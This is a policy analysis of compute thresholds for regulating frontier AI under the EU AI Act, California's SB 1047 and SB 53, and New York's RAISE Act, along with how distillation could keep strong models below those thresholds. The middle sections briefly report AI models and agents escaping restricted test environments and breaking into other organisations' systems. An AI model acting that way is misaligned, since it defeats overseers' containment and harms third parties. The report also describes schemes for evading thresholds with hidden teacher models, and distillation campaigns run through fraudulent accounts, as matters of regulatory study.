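The Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold by a delegated act, a legal measure that it adopts itself under powers granted by a law and that the Parliament or the member states' governments can block. Article 51 requires it to do so when better algorithms or more efficient hardware mean the threshold no longer reflects the state of the art. It can also use delegated acts to add benchmarks and other indicators, or to amend the criteria in Annex XIII.

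This is much quicker than amending a statute. It also leaves a good deal to the Commission's judgement, since the duty applies only "when necessary" and the Act sets no date for reviewing the number. The phrase "state of the art" could justify moving the number in either direction. Larger training runs are a reason to raise it if the law is meant to cover only the leading models, while better algorithms are a reason to lower it if the aim is to catch every model with a given ability.

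### What counts as cumulative compute

The preamble to the Act includes compute used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training data that a model produces) in the total. The European Commission says more generally that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions.

| Compute spent on | Counts towards 10²⁵? |
|---|---|
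| Pre-training, fine-tuning and any other training that changes the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away | Yes |
| Training earlier models whose parameters the developer merges into the new model or starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (attempts to make the model misbehave) | No |
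| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |
| Helper models, such as those that score answers during training | No |
| The parent model in distillation | No |

The exceptions are mostly sensible. If evaluations counted, a company near the threshold would have a reason to test less. Failed experiments improve the model only through what staff learn from them. Excluding parent models is more contentious, because much of a distilled model's ability can come from its parent.

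The 10²³ threshold uses a narrower count, limited to compute that directly changes the parameters. For either threshold, the Commission accepts an estimate accurate to within 30 percent, so a provider could in good faith report 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model that took 1.1 × 10²⁵. The Commission also counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. That avoids arguments over conversion rates, but it treats a less demanding 8-bit calculation like a more exact 32-bit one.

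### When a modifier becomes the provider

The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run, and it counts further work by the original provider, or on its behalf, as part of the same model. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

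Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training, 1.5 × 10²⁴ for generating private synthetic data and 2.5 × 10²⁴ for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The total is 1.2 × 10²⁵, so the Act presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities, even though pre-training alone would have fallen below the threshold. Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of that total, or 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A medical software company that fine-tunes the model on clinical notes with 5 × 10²² FLOP uses one eightieth of that amount and does not become a provider. A company that continues training with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP becomes a provider, and the Commission presumes that its version also has high-impact capabilities. That company must notify the Commission and meet the duties for systemic risk.

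Modifiers often don't know how much compute was used to train the original model. If they can't estimate it either, they become providers when their modification uses more than a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other model. This fallback is extremely strict for models just under the systemic-risk line. If the original model took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, the threshold is normally 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but it drops to about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, some 90 times lower, when the modifier can't find out or estimate the total.

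The Commission made the criterion relative because adapting a large model on a given amount of data takes more compute than adapting a small one. It acknowledges that few modifications currently reach a third of the original model's training compute, and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. However, a company can change a model a great deal with much less. DeepSeek's post-training of its reasoning model R1 used at most a quarter of the pre-training compute. If another company had done that work on DeepSeek's base model, it would not have become a provider under the one-third criterion, even though the work turned an ordinary language model into one that reasons through problems at length. The Commission could still have found a significant change in capability, since the criterion is only indicative, but the company could not have predicted that from the compute threshold.

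### Duties and enforcement

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Open-source providers are exempt from the documentation duties and the need for a representative if they charge nothing for the model and publish its parameters, architecture and usage information. They lose these exemptions if the model poses systemic risk.

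Systemic risk adds four duties under Article 55:

- evaluating the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing
- assessing and mitigating systemic risks
- reporting serious incidents
- protecting the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks

The Act's compute threshold suits the duties it triggers. Exceeding 10²⁵ FLOP mainly obliges a company to find out what its model can do, so a harmless model covered by mistake needs some extra testing and paperwork but is not kept off the market. Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which most of the relevant companies have signed. Only formal technical standards would give a company a legal presumption that it complies, and the Commission had not requested any for these models by October 2026.

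These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027. The Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models itself, order safety measures, and restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing a request for information is itself grounds for a fine (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission uses these powers only when private discussions with providers, called "technical compliance dialogues", are not enough.

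The power to evaluate models is particularly important for classification, because until August 2026 officials depended on what companies told them about both compute and ability. They can now test a model themselves, if they have enough staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit had 36 people just before the powers took effect. By late September the safety unit had about 40, according to New York Times reporting that Uuk summarises. According to the same reporting, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It was unclear whether the Commission could act, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release.

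### A fixed number for a moving test

The Act combines a fixed compute threshold with a comparison to the most advanced models. Developers can plan around the fixed threshold, which they couldn't do with the moving one that Hooker proposed, and the comparison can correct the result if a model is misclassified.

The standard for "most advanced" rises every year, but the 10²⁵ threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it. The threshold therefore covers more and more models that are no longer near the frontier, and the Commission has to deal with them one rebuttal at a time. Providers can contest the classification when they notify the Commission, and providers of designated models can later ask for a reassessment. Article 52 contains no such later review for a model that was classified through the presumption and has since fallen behind.

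A harder case is a developer that reaches frontier ability with less compute than the threshold, say 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Under Article 51 its model has high-impact capabilities, and the European Commission accepts that the duties begin as soon as a model meets that condition. But a footnote to the Commission's guidelines says that until it adopts benchmarks or other indicators, only the compute threshold and the one-third rule trigger the duty to notify. The developer would have to meet the full safety obligations without having to notify the Commission, and it would have no official measure of whether its model qualified. The version of Article 51 in force at the end of July 2026 contained no benchmarks.

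Capability is the legal test both above and below 10²⁵ FLOP, but the threshold determines who must provide the evidence. Above it, a company must prove that its model is weaker than its compute suggests, and it has both the evidence and a strong incentive to present it. Below it, the company has a strong incentive to keep quiet, and the Commission or its scientific panel must notice the model and make the case for designation.

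## How have California and other US states drawn the line?

California's first bill on the most capable models started with a test much like the European one. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, in February 2024. In its first form, the bill covered any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and any model likely to perform about as well on common benchmarks. Legislators amended the bill ten times before passing it that August, replacing the performance test with a dollar threshold that applied alongside the compute threshold. Later laws in California and New York also combined compute and dollar thresholds.

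### The performance clause

By spring 2024 the clause had a fixed reference year. It covered any model trained with enough compute to match, on general benchmarks, what 10²⁶ operations would have achieved in 2024. A developer with better algorithms therefore couldn't avoid the law simply by training with fewer operations.

The standard stayed at its 2024 level while the cost of reaching it fell. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of three each year, matching a 2024 model trained with 10²⁶ operations would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations in 2028. Those operations would cost less than $1 million at the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler used. Startups and open-source developers objected that a bill aimed at a few giant companies would soon cover them too.

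The duties attached to the clause made this worse. A spring draft of the bill, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), let developers decide whether to make a "positive safety determination" about a model. Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law* explains this as a finding that the model "lacks hazardous capabilities". Another early draft from the California Legislature would have created a Frontier Model Division to receive developers' reports and extended the crime of perjury to their certifications. A small company would have had to predict its benchmark scores before training, decide whether they counted as "similar", and risk prosecution over what it certified.

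In June 2024 legislators replaced the clause with a minimum training cost of $100 million. Startups could then tell from their budgets that the bill didn't cover them, but the bill lost its only means of reaching an efficient model that was as capable as a covered one. Models as good as the best of 2024 have since become ordinary, so the original clause would by now cover many developers of unexceptional models. Comparing each model with the current frontier would have avoided that, but developers would have found this test even harder to apply before training.

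### SB 1047 as the Legislature passed it

The final text of the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024) defined a covered model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. The developer had to calculate this cost from average cloud prices at the start of training.

The cost condition would have mattered more as computing became cheaper. Completing 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million chip-hours on NVIDIA H100s running at 40 percent utilisation. That costs more than $100 million if each chip rents for more than about $1.44 an hour, as it did in 2024. Below that price, a model would have needed more than 10²⁶ operations to meet the cost condition, and at half that price it would have needed 2 × 10²⁶. The bill's effective compute threshold would therefore have risen as prices fell, and an annual inflation adjustment would have raised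 it slightly more.

From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have set the compute threshold by regulation, subject to approval by a new Board of Frontier Models. The training-cost threshold was fixed in the statute, so the agency could have lowered the compute threshold but could not have covered a model that cost less than $100 million to train, however dangerous.

Under a separate test for fine-tuning, a company that fine-tuned a covered model became the developer of a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations costing more than $10 million. Below that level, the bill generally treated the modified copy as a "derivative" and left the original developer to guard against its dangers. But the definition of a derivative also mentioned a cost above $10 million, so under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for less was neither a new model nor a derivative unless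 it was also combined with other software. This was probably a drafting error, since most fine-tuning is cheap.

SB 1047 would also have put duties on companies that rent out computing. The operator of a large cluster would have had to assess whether a customer planned to train a covered model whenever the customer used enough computing to do so. The bill defined a cluster partly by a capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations a second, enough to reach 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days at full speed. These assessments would have given the state a source of information on training runs besides the developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules, notes that SB 53 and New York's law put obligations only on model developers.

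Before training a covered model, the developer had to be able to shut it down completely and adopt a written safety protocol. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. Outside auditors were to check compliance every year from 2026.

### The veto and the replies

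Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main objection to its scope was that it depended on a model's size and not on whether the system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. According to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, Newsom thought the bill overreached by applying stringent standards to basic AI functions. He also warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as large ones, and that a law covering only expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

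Wiener replied that the governor was faulting the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. The first complaint, that large models do many harmless things, calls for regulating uses, while the second, that small models may be dangerous, calls for testing models' capabilities, whatever their size or use.

Supporters had a better answer on high-risk settings. The bill covered harms such as weapons and attacks on infrastructure, and someone who wants help making a weapon can ask a general chatbot that nobody has installed in a hospital or power station. A rule based on deployment in high-risk settings would cover a program that ranks patients but miss the chatbot. The ban on release also depended on the risk of critical harm, which excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

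Newsom still had a point about the burden on companies. A company with a large enough model would have needed the audit, the protocol and the shutdown capability even if its customers only used the model to summarise emails. The objection is to heavy duties triggered by a crude proxy, and it supports lightening the duties at least as much as changing the trigger.

After the veto, Newsom convened the working group that produced the California report on frontier AI. According to a law firm's summary on the Open Legal Blog Archive, the report warned that thresholds based on a developer's properties, such as its headcount, could overlook key players, and suggested that training compute might be the most attractive option for policymakers.

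### SB 53

Wiener's second bill, SB 53, kept SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ operations but attached much lighter requirements to it. Wiener describes SB 1047 as focused on liability and SB 53 as focused on transparency. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, although its trigger, like that of SB 1047, which he had vetoed, ignores the setting in which people use a model.

The law contains three definitions, which the California Department of Technology reproduces:

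- A *frontier model* is a foundation model whose training took more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. Because integer operations count too, a developer gains nothing by switching to integer arithmetic.
- A *frontier developer* is a person who has trained such a model or begun to.
- A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

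The count includes compute used for later modifications to the model. The definition has no minimum training cost, so the compute threshold will not rise as chips get cheaper.

Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state. Only large frontier developers must also publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk, follow it, and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Civil penalties also apply only to large frontier developers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that most of the law's requirements apply only to developers that meet both thresholds. A startup that has raised $2 billion, sold little and trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would have been subject to every duty in SB 1047, but is subject only to the lighter ones in SB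 53.

Legislators had considered a wider scope, but they excluded foundation models below the compute threshold to meet opponents' concerns, according to a September 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly. The state therefore cannot bring in a model that falls below 10²⁶ operations, whereas European officials can designate a model of any size.

Judging by Anthropic's disclosure, some of the strongest models of 2026 fall below the line. A company that has trained at least one model above the line must still have a framework, but SB 53 doesn't require it to publish a release report for a model that took 9 × 10²⁵ operations, even if that model is its best.

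SB 53 addresses such gaps through a yearly review. Besides the criteria about early, simple and verifiable determinations, the law gives the Department of Technology an aim for each definition. "Frontier model" should apply to models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" to companies at that frontier, and "large frontier developer" to those that are well resourced. A strong model below 10²⁶ operations is evidence that the "frontier model" definition has missed its aim. The department took comments on the three definitions until 1 June 2026. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an official list of the reviews due, showed no completed review in August 2026.

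### Fine-tuning someone else's model

Many companies fine-tune an open-weight model, whose parameters anybody can copy, instead of training one from scratch. Curl (2025) asked whether such a company must count the compute that the original developer used, in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (Lawfare).

Curl thinks the statute seems to cover companies that fine-tune other developers' models, because it adds up compute across pre-training, fine-tuning and other stages. That reading has odd results. Airbnb makes extensive use of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Airbnb fine-tuned a Qwen model for customer service, and the original training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations, Airbnb might count as a frontier developer, and its revenue would make it a large one. Airbnb might not know this, and a regulator wouldn't either, because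 Alibaba had not disclosed how much compute it used for Qwen.

Under the opposite reading, Curl writes, firms such as Cursor (a coding tool), Harvey (legal software) and Character.AI (chatbots) could avoid the law by fine-tuning open-weight models. They could then offer customers abilities at or near the frontier with little oversight.

Airbnb would have a good reply in the definition of a frontier developer, which requires that the person "has used, or intends to use, at least as much computing power" as the definition of a frontier model specifies. The natural meaning is that the company must itself use that much, so a company's model could be a frontier model even if the company is not a frontier developer. But the definition of a frontier model counts both the original training run and any computing power "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", and doesn't make clear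 whether that developer must have trained the preceding model. Because each definition depends on the other, a court could read them either way.

The choice makes a large difference. Suppose a company with $10 billion in revenue fine-tunes an open-weight model that took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train and cost more than $100 million.

| Rule | Fine-tuning compute that makes the company responsible |
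|---|---|
| EU guidelines (one third of the original) | More than 4 × 10²⁵ |
| SB 1047 | At least 3 × 10²⁵, if it costs over $10 million |
| SB 53, counting everyone's compute | Any amount |
| SB 53, counting only the company's own | More than 10²⁶ |

The European rule and the vetoed bill would have given similar answers, though their drafters reached them differently. SB 53 has no separate rule for fine-tuning. Depending on which of two readings applies, the amount of fine-tuning that triggers the law could be a few hours on one machine or one of the largest training runs in the world.

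As a compromise, Curl proposes counting all the compute but limiting "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. That would include Google and Microsoft and leave out Airbnb, the oddest case. But "substantial" would need defining, and a company still couldn't count compute that the original developer kept secret. Curl also writes as though the Department of Technology could make the change, but it can only recommend one. Until the Legislature acts, the most likely way to settle the law's meaning is for the Attorney General to sue a company that fine-tuned somebody else's model.

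Curl raises a similar question about distillation, since SB 53 does not state whether the compute of the larger "teacher" model counts towards the smaller model's total.

### New York, Illinois and Michigan

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), as the legislature passed it in June 2025, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in compute to train. It also covered models distilled from these if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* objects that New York went further than California by including expensive models and even smaller ones costing $5 million. But the $100 million minimum was an additional condition that narrowed the compute test, and only the distillation clause widened it.

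Like the minimums in SB 1047, the $5 million minimum was meant to spare small firms. But a developer could distil a strong model for less than that and not be covered by the law.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it along California's lines. The rewrite kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but, like SB 53, used $500 million in revenue to determine which developers have the main duties. It's unclear whether the distillation clause survived, so the June 2025 text may not reflect current law on that point. The two states' requirements still differ. CSIS gives New York's deadline for reporting an incident as 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days.

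By October 2026 Illinois had a frontier law too. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, which generally favours light regulation, groups the California, New York and Illinois laws together as rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It endorses mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the New York and Illinois laws as inspired by California's SB 53. It also says that California still has to choose which companies SB 53 should cover as it puts the law into effect.

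Michigan's proposed House Bill 4668 would use spending thresholds instead of a compute threshold. It would cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on any single model.

| Text | Compute | Money | Models made from other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, first draft | Over 10²⁶, or similar benchmark performance | None | Exempted some derivatives |
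| SB 1047, final | Over 10²⁶; state agency resets it from 2027 | Training cost over $100 million | New model if fine-tuning takes 3 × 10²⁵ and over $10 million |
| SB 53 | Over 10²⁶, including later modifications | Revenue over $500 million for most duties | No separate rule |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | Over 10²⁶ | Training compute over $100 million | Distilled models costing over $5 million |
| Michigan HB 4668 | None | $100 million a year, and $5 million on one model | No separate rule |

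The Reason Foundation worries that the states are taking different approaches. The numbers in California's and New York's enacted laws have since moved closer together, largely because New York copied California. This makes things simpler for developers, but if 10²⁶ is the wrong number, two of the country's most important states have the same gap.

### Heavier duties on the same line

In 2026, a series of incidents in which AI agents escaped test environments and broke into other organisations' systems changed the politics in California. Newsom responded on 18 September with the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). It sets deadlines in 2027 for carrying out two new laws on the independent organisations that will check AI companies, and it asked the Government Operations Agency for advice on four possible changes to state law:

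- placing independent verifiers inside the laboratories of all large frontier developers
- having such verifiers check the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies file
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular checks that it works
- widening the definition of a reportable incident to include a range of cases in which a developer loses control of a model

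Kuang (2026) points out in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that some of these ideas came from SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed. The bill would have required a full shutdown capability and yearly outside audits.

The order did not address whether 10²⁶ operations is still the right threshold, although that question was already before the Department of Technology. Its wording relies on that threshold because it uses SB 53's terms "large frontier developer" and "frontier model". If legislators added these duties without revisiting the definitions, one company could have inspectors in its offices while another, using only a few percent less training compute, had none. Newsom objected in 2024 to stringent standards based on size, an objection SB 53 avoided because its duties were light.

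The Government Operations Agency published its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. According to the official summary, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends that the state itself set baseline standards "that all AI companies must follow". Under its recommendations, companies would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and could cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI.

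There is no proposal to change the 10²⁶ definition in that summary or in the fuller list in the Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a reprinted CalMatters story. One proposal on the fuller list would cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. Another would make developers disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, computing that SB 53's count of training operations leaves out.

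In the published descriptions, the new standards apply to "all AI companies", independent oversight applies to powerful models, and the duty to demonstrate a shutdown applies to developers of large AI systems. None of these phrases is precise enough for a company to tell whether it is covered. Taken literally, "all AI companies" includes a two-person startup that fine-tunes a small model, and mandatory outside testing at every stage would cost such a firm far more than the risk could justify. If the phrase is shorthand for SB 53's large frontier developers, the state would be attaching much heavier duties to a definition that already misses some of the strongest models.

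Legislators could keep the threshold of 10²⁶ operations for disclosure and use a capability test for inspections and shutdown orders. They could also let a state agency designate models below that threshold for regulation, as the European Commission can. A federal definition would complicate either choice, because the Department of Technology would normally have to align its recommendations with that definition.

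California's legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December 2026. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with legislators from January on carrying out the recommendations. The Department of Technology's advice on the definitions is also due that month.

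## Can distillation or reuse keep a strong model under the line?

A developer can make a capable model with little training by building on an existing model, or by having a modest model use more compute on each answer. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines how these techniques interact with the EU AI Act, Executive Order 14110 and California's SB 1047. The paper predates the European Commission's guidelines, the order has been revoked, and the bill was vetoed, but the techniques raise the same questions under SB 53.

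| Technique | What the developer does | Estimated saving in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one | Up to about 10 times |
| Heavy fine-tuning | Continues training an existing model | None, but it splits the total between two runs |
| Expansion | Adds untrained parameters to a trained model and continues training | 20 to 76 percent |
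| Extra inference | Lets the finished model do more work on each request | About 100 times, for 100 to 1,000 times more compute per request |

The estimates are rough, because they come from experiments that researchers designed for other purposes.

### Whose compute counts in distillation

In distillation, a strong "teacher" model produces text and a "student" model trains on it. Suppose a company uses 10²⁶ operations to train a teacher with 10¹² active parameters. The teacher needs about 2 × 10¹² operations to write one token, so writing 10¹² tokens of solutions, code and explanations takes about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. The company then trains a student with 30 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens, a tenth of them from the teacher. At six operations per parameter per token, training the student takes 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations.

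| What the law counts | Student's total | EU threshold, 10²⁵ | Californian threshold, 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's own training | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | Below | Below |
| That, plus writing the synthetic data | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | Below | Below |
| All of that, plus training the teacher | 1.04 × 10²⁶ | Above | Above |

The European Commission uses the second method. Under that method, the teacher would have to generate more than four trillion tokens to put the student over the EU threshold. It is unclear which method applies under California's SB 53.

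The student's developer still has the EU's basic duties for general-purpose models, because the student's own training took more than 10²³ operations. Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a blog on technology law, interprets the Commission's guidelines as also counting the original model's compute toward that lower line when a developer distils a smaller variant from it. If that is right, the teacher's compute helps decide whether a company owes documentation but not whether it owes safety testing.

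### How much ability the student gets

The example matters only if the student performs much better than ordinary models trained with the same compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation can reduce the compute needed by up to a factor of ten. With a tenfold reduction, the student would perform like an ordinary model trained with 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, well above the EU threshold. But in the one experiment they plot, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 percent less compute, a reduction by a factor of 2.5. At that rate, the student would perform like an ordinary model trained with 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold, so it would be correct to exclude it.

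The higher figure rests partly on comparisons of model size. One distilled version of the language model BERT has 7.5 times fewer parameters than the original, and another has 40 percent fewer. But training compute doesn't necessarily fall in proportion to size, because it also depends on how many tokens the model reads. Smaller models are often somewhat weaker, too. Two related techniques give reductions closer to tenfold, but for agents that learn by trial and error. In "kickstarting", an agent learns partly from trained agents. In one experiment, a kickstarted agent matched one trained from scratch in about a tenth of the steps, then surpassed it. In "reincarnation", developers reuse an earlier agent's training to produce a new one. This cuts compute by a factor of 10 to 15 if the aim is to match the earlier agent, but only two to five if the aim is to beat it.

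More recent evidence comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on abuse of its Claude models. The company's own research found that distillation can greatly improve a model's coding, reasoning and ability to work as an agent. It also found that a student model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the teacher's outputs contain little about those subjects. The second finding is worrying for regulators because they couldn't rule out a risk by checking the training data for dangerous topics. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping people from copying its models, so independent researchers should repeat the work.

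### The accusations against Chinese developers

OpenAI privately began raising concerns about distillation soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, according to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026). In February 2026, OpenAI told the US House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models, and that it had detected new methods of evading OpenAI's defences.

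Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed 13 million of these to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in June Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts to run nearly 29 million exchanges since April.

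The figures that Anthropic published in September were much larger:

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

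Even the largest of these campaigns would add little to a compute count. If each of Alibaba's exchanges produced 5,000 tokens, Claude would have generated about 755 billion tokens. At the number of operations per token in the example above, that would have taken about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a seventh of the EU threshold.

The US government made its own accusation in September, in a joint cybersecurity advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and wrote that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data taken from American models.

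The advisory says DeepSeek distilled twelve American models to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. These models could have contributed only to later versions, so the list doesn't explain how DeepSeek made the R1 that surprised the industry. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure how much distillation matters across China's AI sector. Counts of exchanges show that somebody collected a lot of data, but not how much it improved the resulting models.

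The accused companies have said little in public. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded when TechInformed covered Anthropic's February accusation, and in June Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian called distillation a widely adopted way of compressing models and described the accusations as an attempt to "kick away the ladder". In September Anthropic added SenseTime to its accusations, alleging that it had bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. That month China warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, according to Martindale (2026), in *US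 frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

Tian is right that distillation is an ordinary technique. Anthropic itself calls it legitimate and says frontier labs routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions for customers. It objects to fake accounts, breaches of its terms of service and the copying of a competitor's product.

### Evasion and ordinary engineering

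The alleged motives in these cases are to save time, money and chips, which American export controls make hard for Chinese companies to buy. None of the accusations involves avoiding an AI law, and there is no public evidence that any developer has distilled a model to stay under a compute threshold.

Pistillo and Villalobos describe how a developer could deliberately evade a threshold by training a teacher above it, never releasing that teacher, and selling only a student that falls below. They call the teacher "incognito" and add that the plan depends on whether regulators check for unreleased models. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes the European version, in which the company never markets or uses the teacher in the EU. Under the Commission's guidelines, using a model internally can count as placing it on the market if the process is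 essential to a product, so a regulator could argue that the teacher was essential to the student. Nobody has tested this argument, and the regulator would first have to learn that the teacher existed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found a lack of independent checks, and this gap extends to distillation.

A company that hides its teacher model and a company that sells both teacher and student can end up with identical students and identical compute totals. For safety, the important difference is whether somebody with legal duties has tested the teacher. When a company covered by the law releases a strong model and then a small distilled version of it, exempting the small version does little harm, because the company has already had to look for dangers in the stronger one. When the teacher is hidden, outsiders can't be sure that anyone has had to do this.

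A model distilled from a competitor's model may be the most dangerous case. Its developer has never tested the original model, and Anthropic warns that the safeguards that prevent misuse of Claude do not carry over to an unauthorised copy. A rule against deliberate evasion would miss this case because the developer is not trying to avoid AI regulation, but an effect-based rule could cover it regardless of intent.

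### What lawmakers could do about distillation

The mildest option is to count the compute used to generate synthetic data, as the Commission does. This is easy for a company that uses its own teacher, because it knows the model's size and how much text it generated. A company that buys or collects another developer's outputs would usually have to guess the teacher's size. The larger problem is that the rule rarely changes whether a model crosses the line, because running a teacher takes far less compute than training it.

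Pistillo and Villalobos suggest going further by covering a student whenever its teacher is above the threshold. This rule would catch the student in the example, but it would also catch many harmless models. A tiny model that sorts customers' emails would carry the duties of a frontier model if its developer had used a frontier model to write the training examples. Pistillo and Villalobos mention Orca, a model with 13 billion parameters that a team of six people trained on the outputs of GPT-4 and ChatGPT. Lawmakers could exclude cases like these by setting a minimum, such as a share of the student's training data, but developers would then have a new number to stay under. The teacher's compute may also be secret. The rule works best when the same company made both models, since that company has the compute figures and is the only one that could be hiding a teacher.

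Their alternative is a lower threshold for students, set by dividing the normal one by the compute that distillation saves. With a tenfold saving, the European threshold would be 10²⁴ operations and an American one 10²⁵. The student in the example would be above the European threshold and below the American one. Pistillo and Villalobos thought this manageable because fewer than 40 organisations had trained models above 10²⁴ operations by the end of 2024. That number will have grown since, and developers now use synthetic data so widely that the lower threshold could apply to almost all of them. If distillation's true compute saving is closer to 2.5 times, dividing by ten would also cover many models weaker than those the law is meant to regulate.

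Lawmakers could also write a distillation clause into the statute, like the one in New York's bill of June 2025. At the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler used, computing for the student in the example would cost about $1.3 million, or $2.7 million including the text generated by the teacher. Both figures are below New York's minimum of $5 million, and lowering that minimum would bring in small companies. The clause also requires proof that distillation took place. If the student's developer denies it, the best evidence is in the account records of the company that owns the teacher, which may be a competitor.

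The last option is to judge the student by what it can do, however the developer made it. Harned thinks the hidden-teacher strategy could fail in the EU because Article 51 lets the Commission classify a model by its capabilities, using benchmarks and other technical tools. Testing capabilities is the only option that works the same way for distillation, expansion and techniques not yet invented. It is also the most work for the regulator, which has to notice the student, test it and defend the result. If the developer has published the student's parameters, other people will already have copies by the time the regulator finishes.

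### Fine-tuning and expansion

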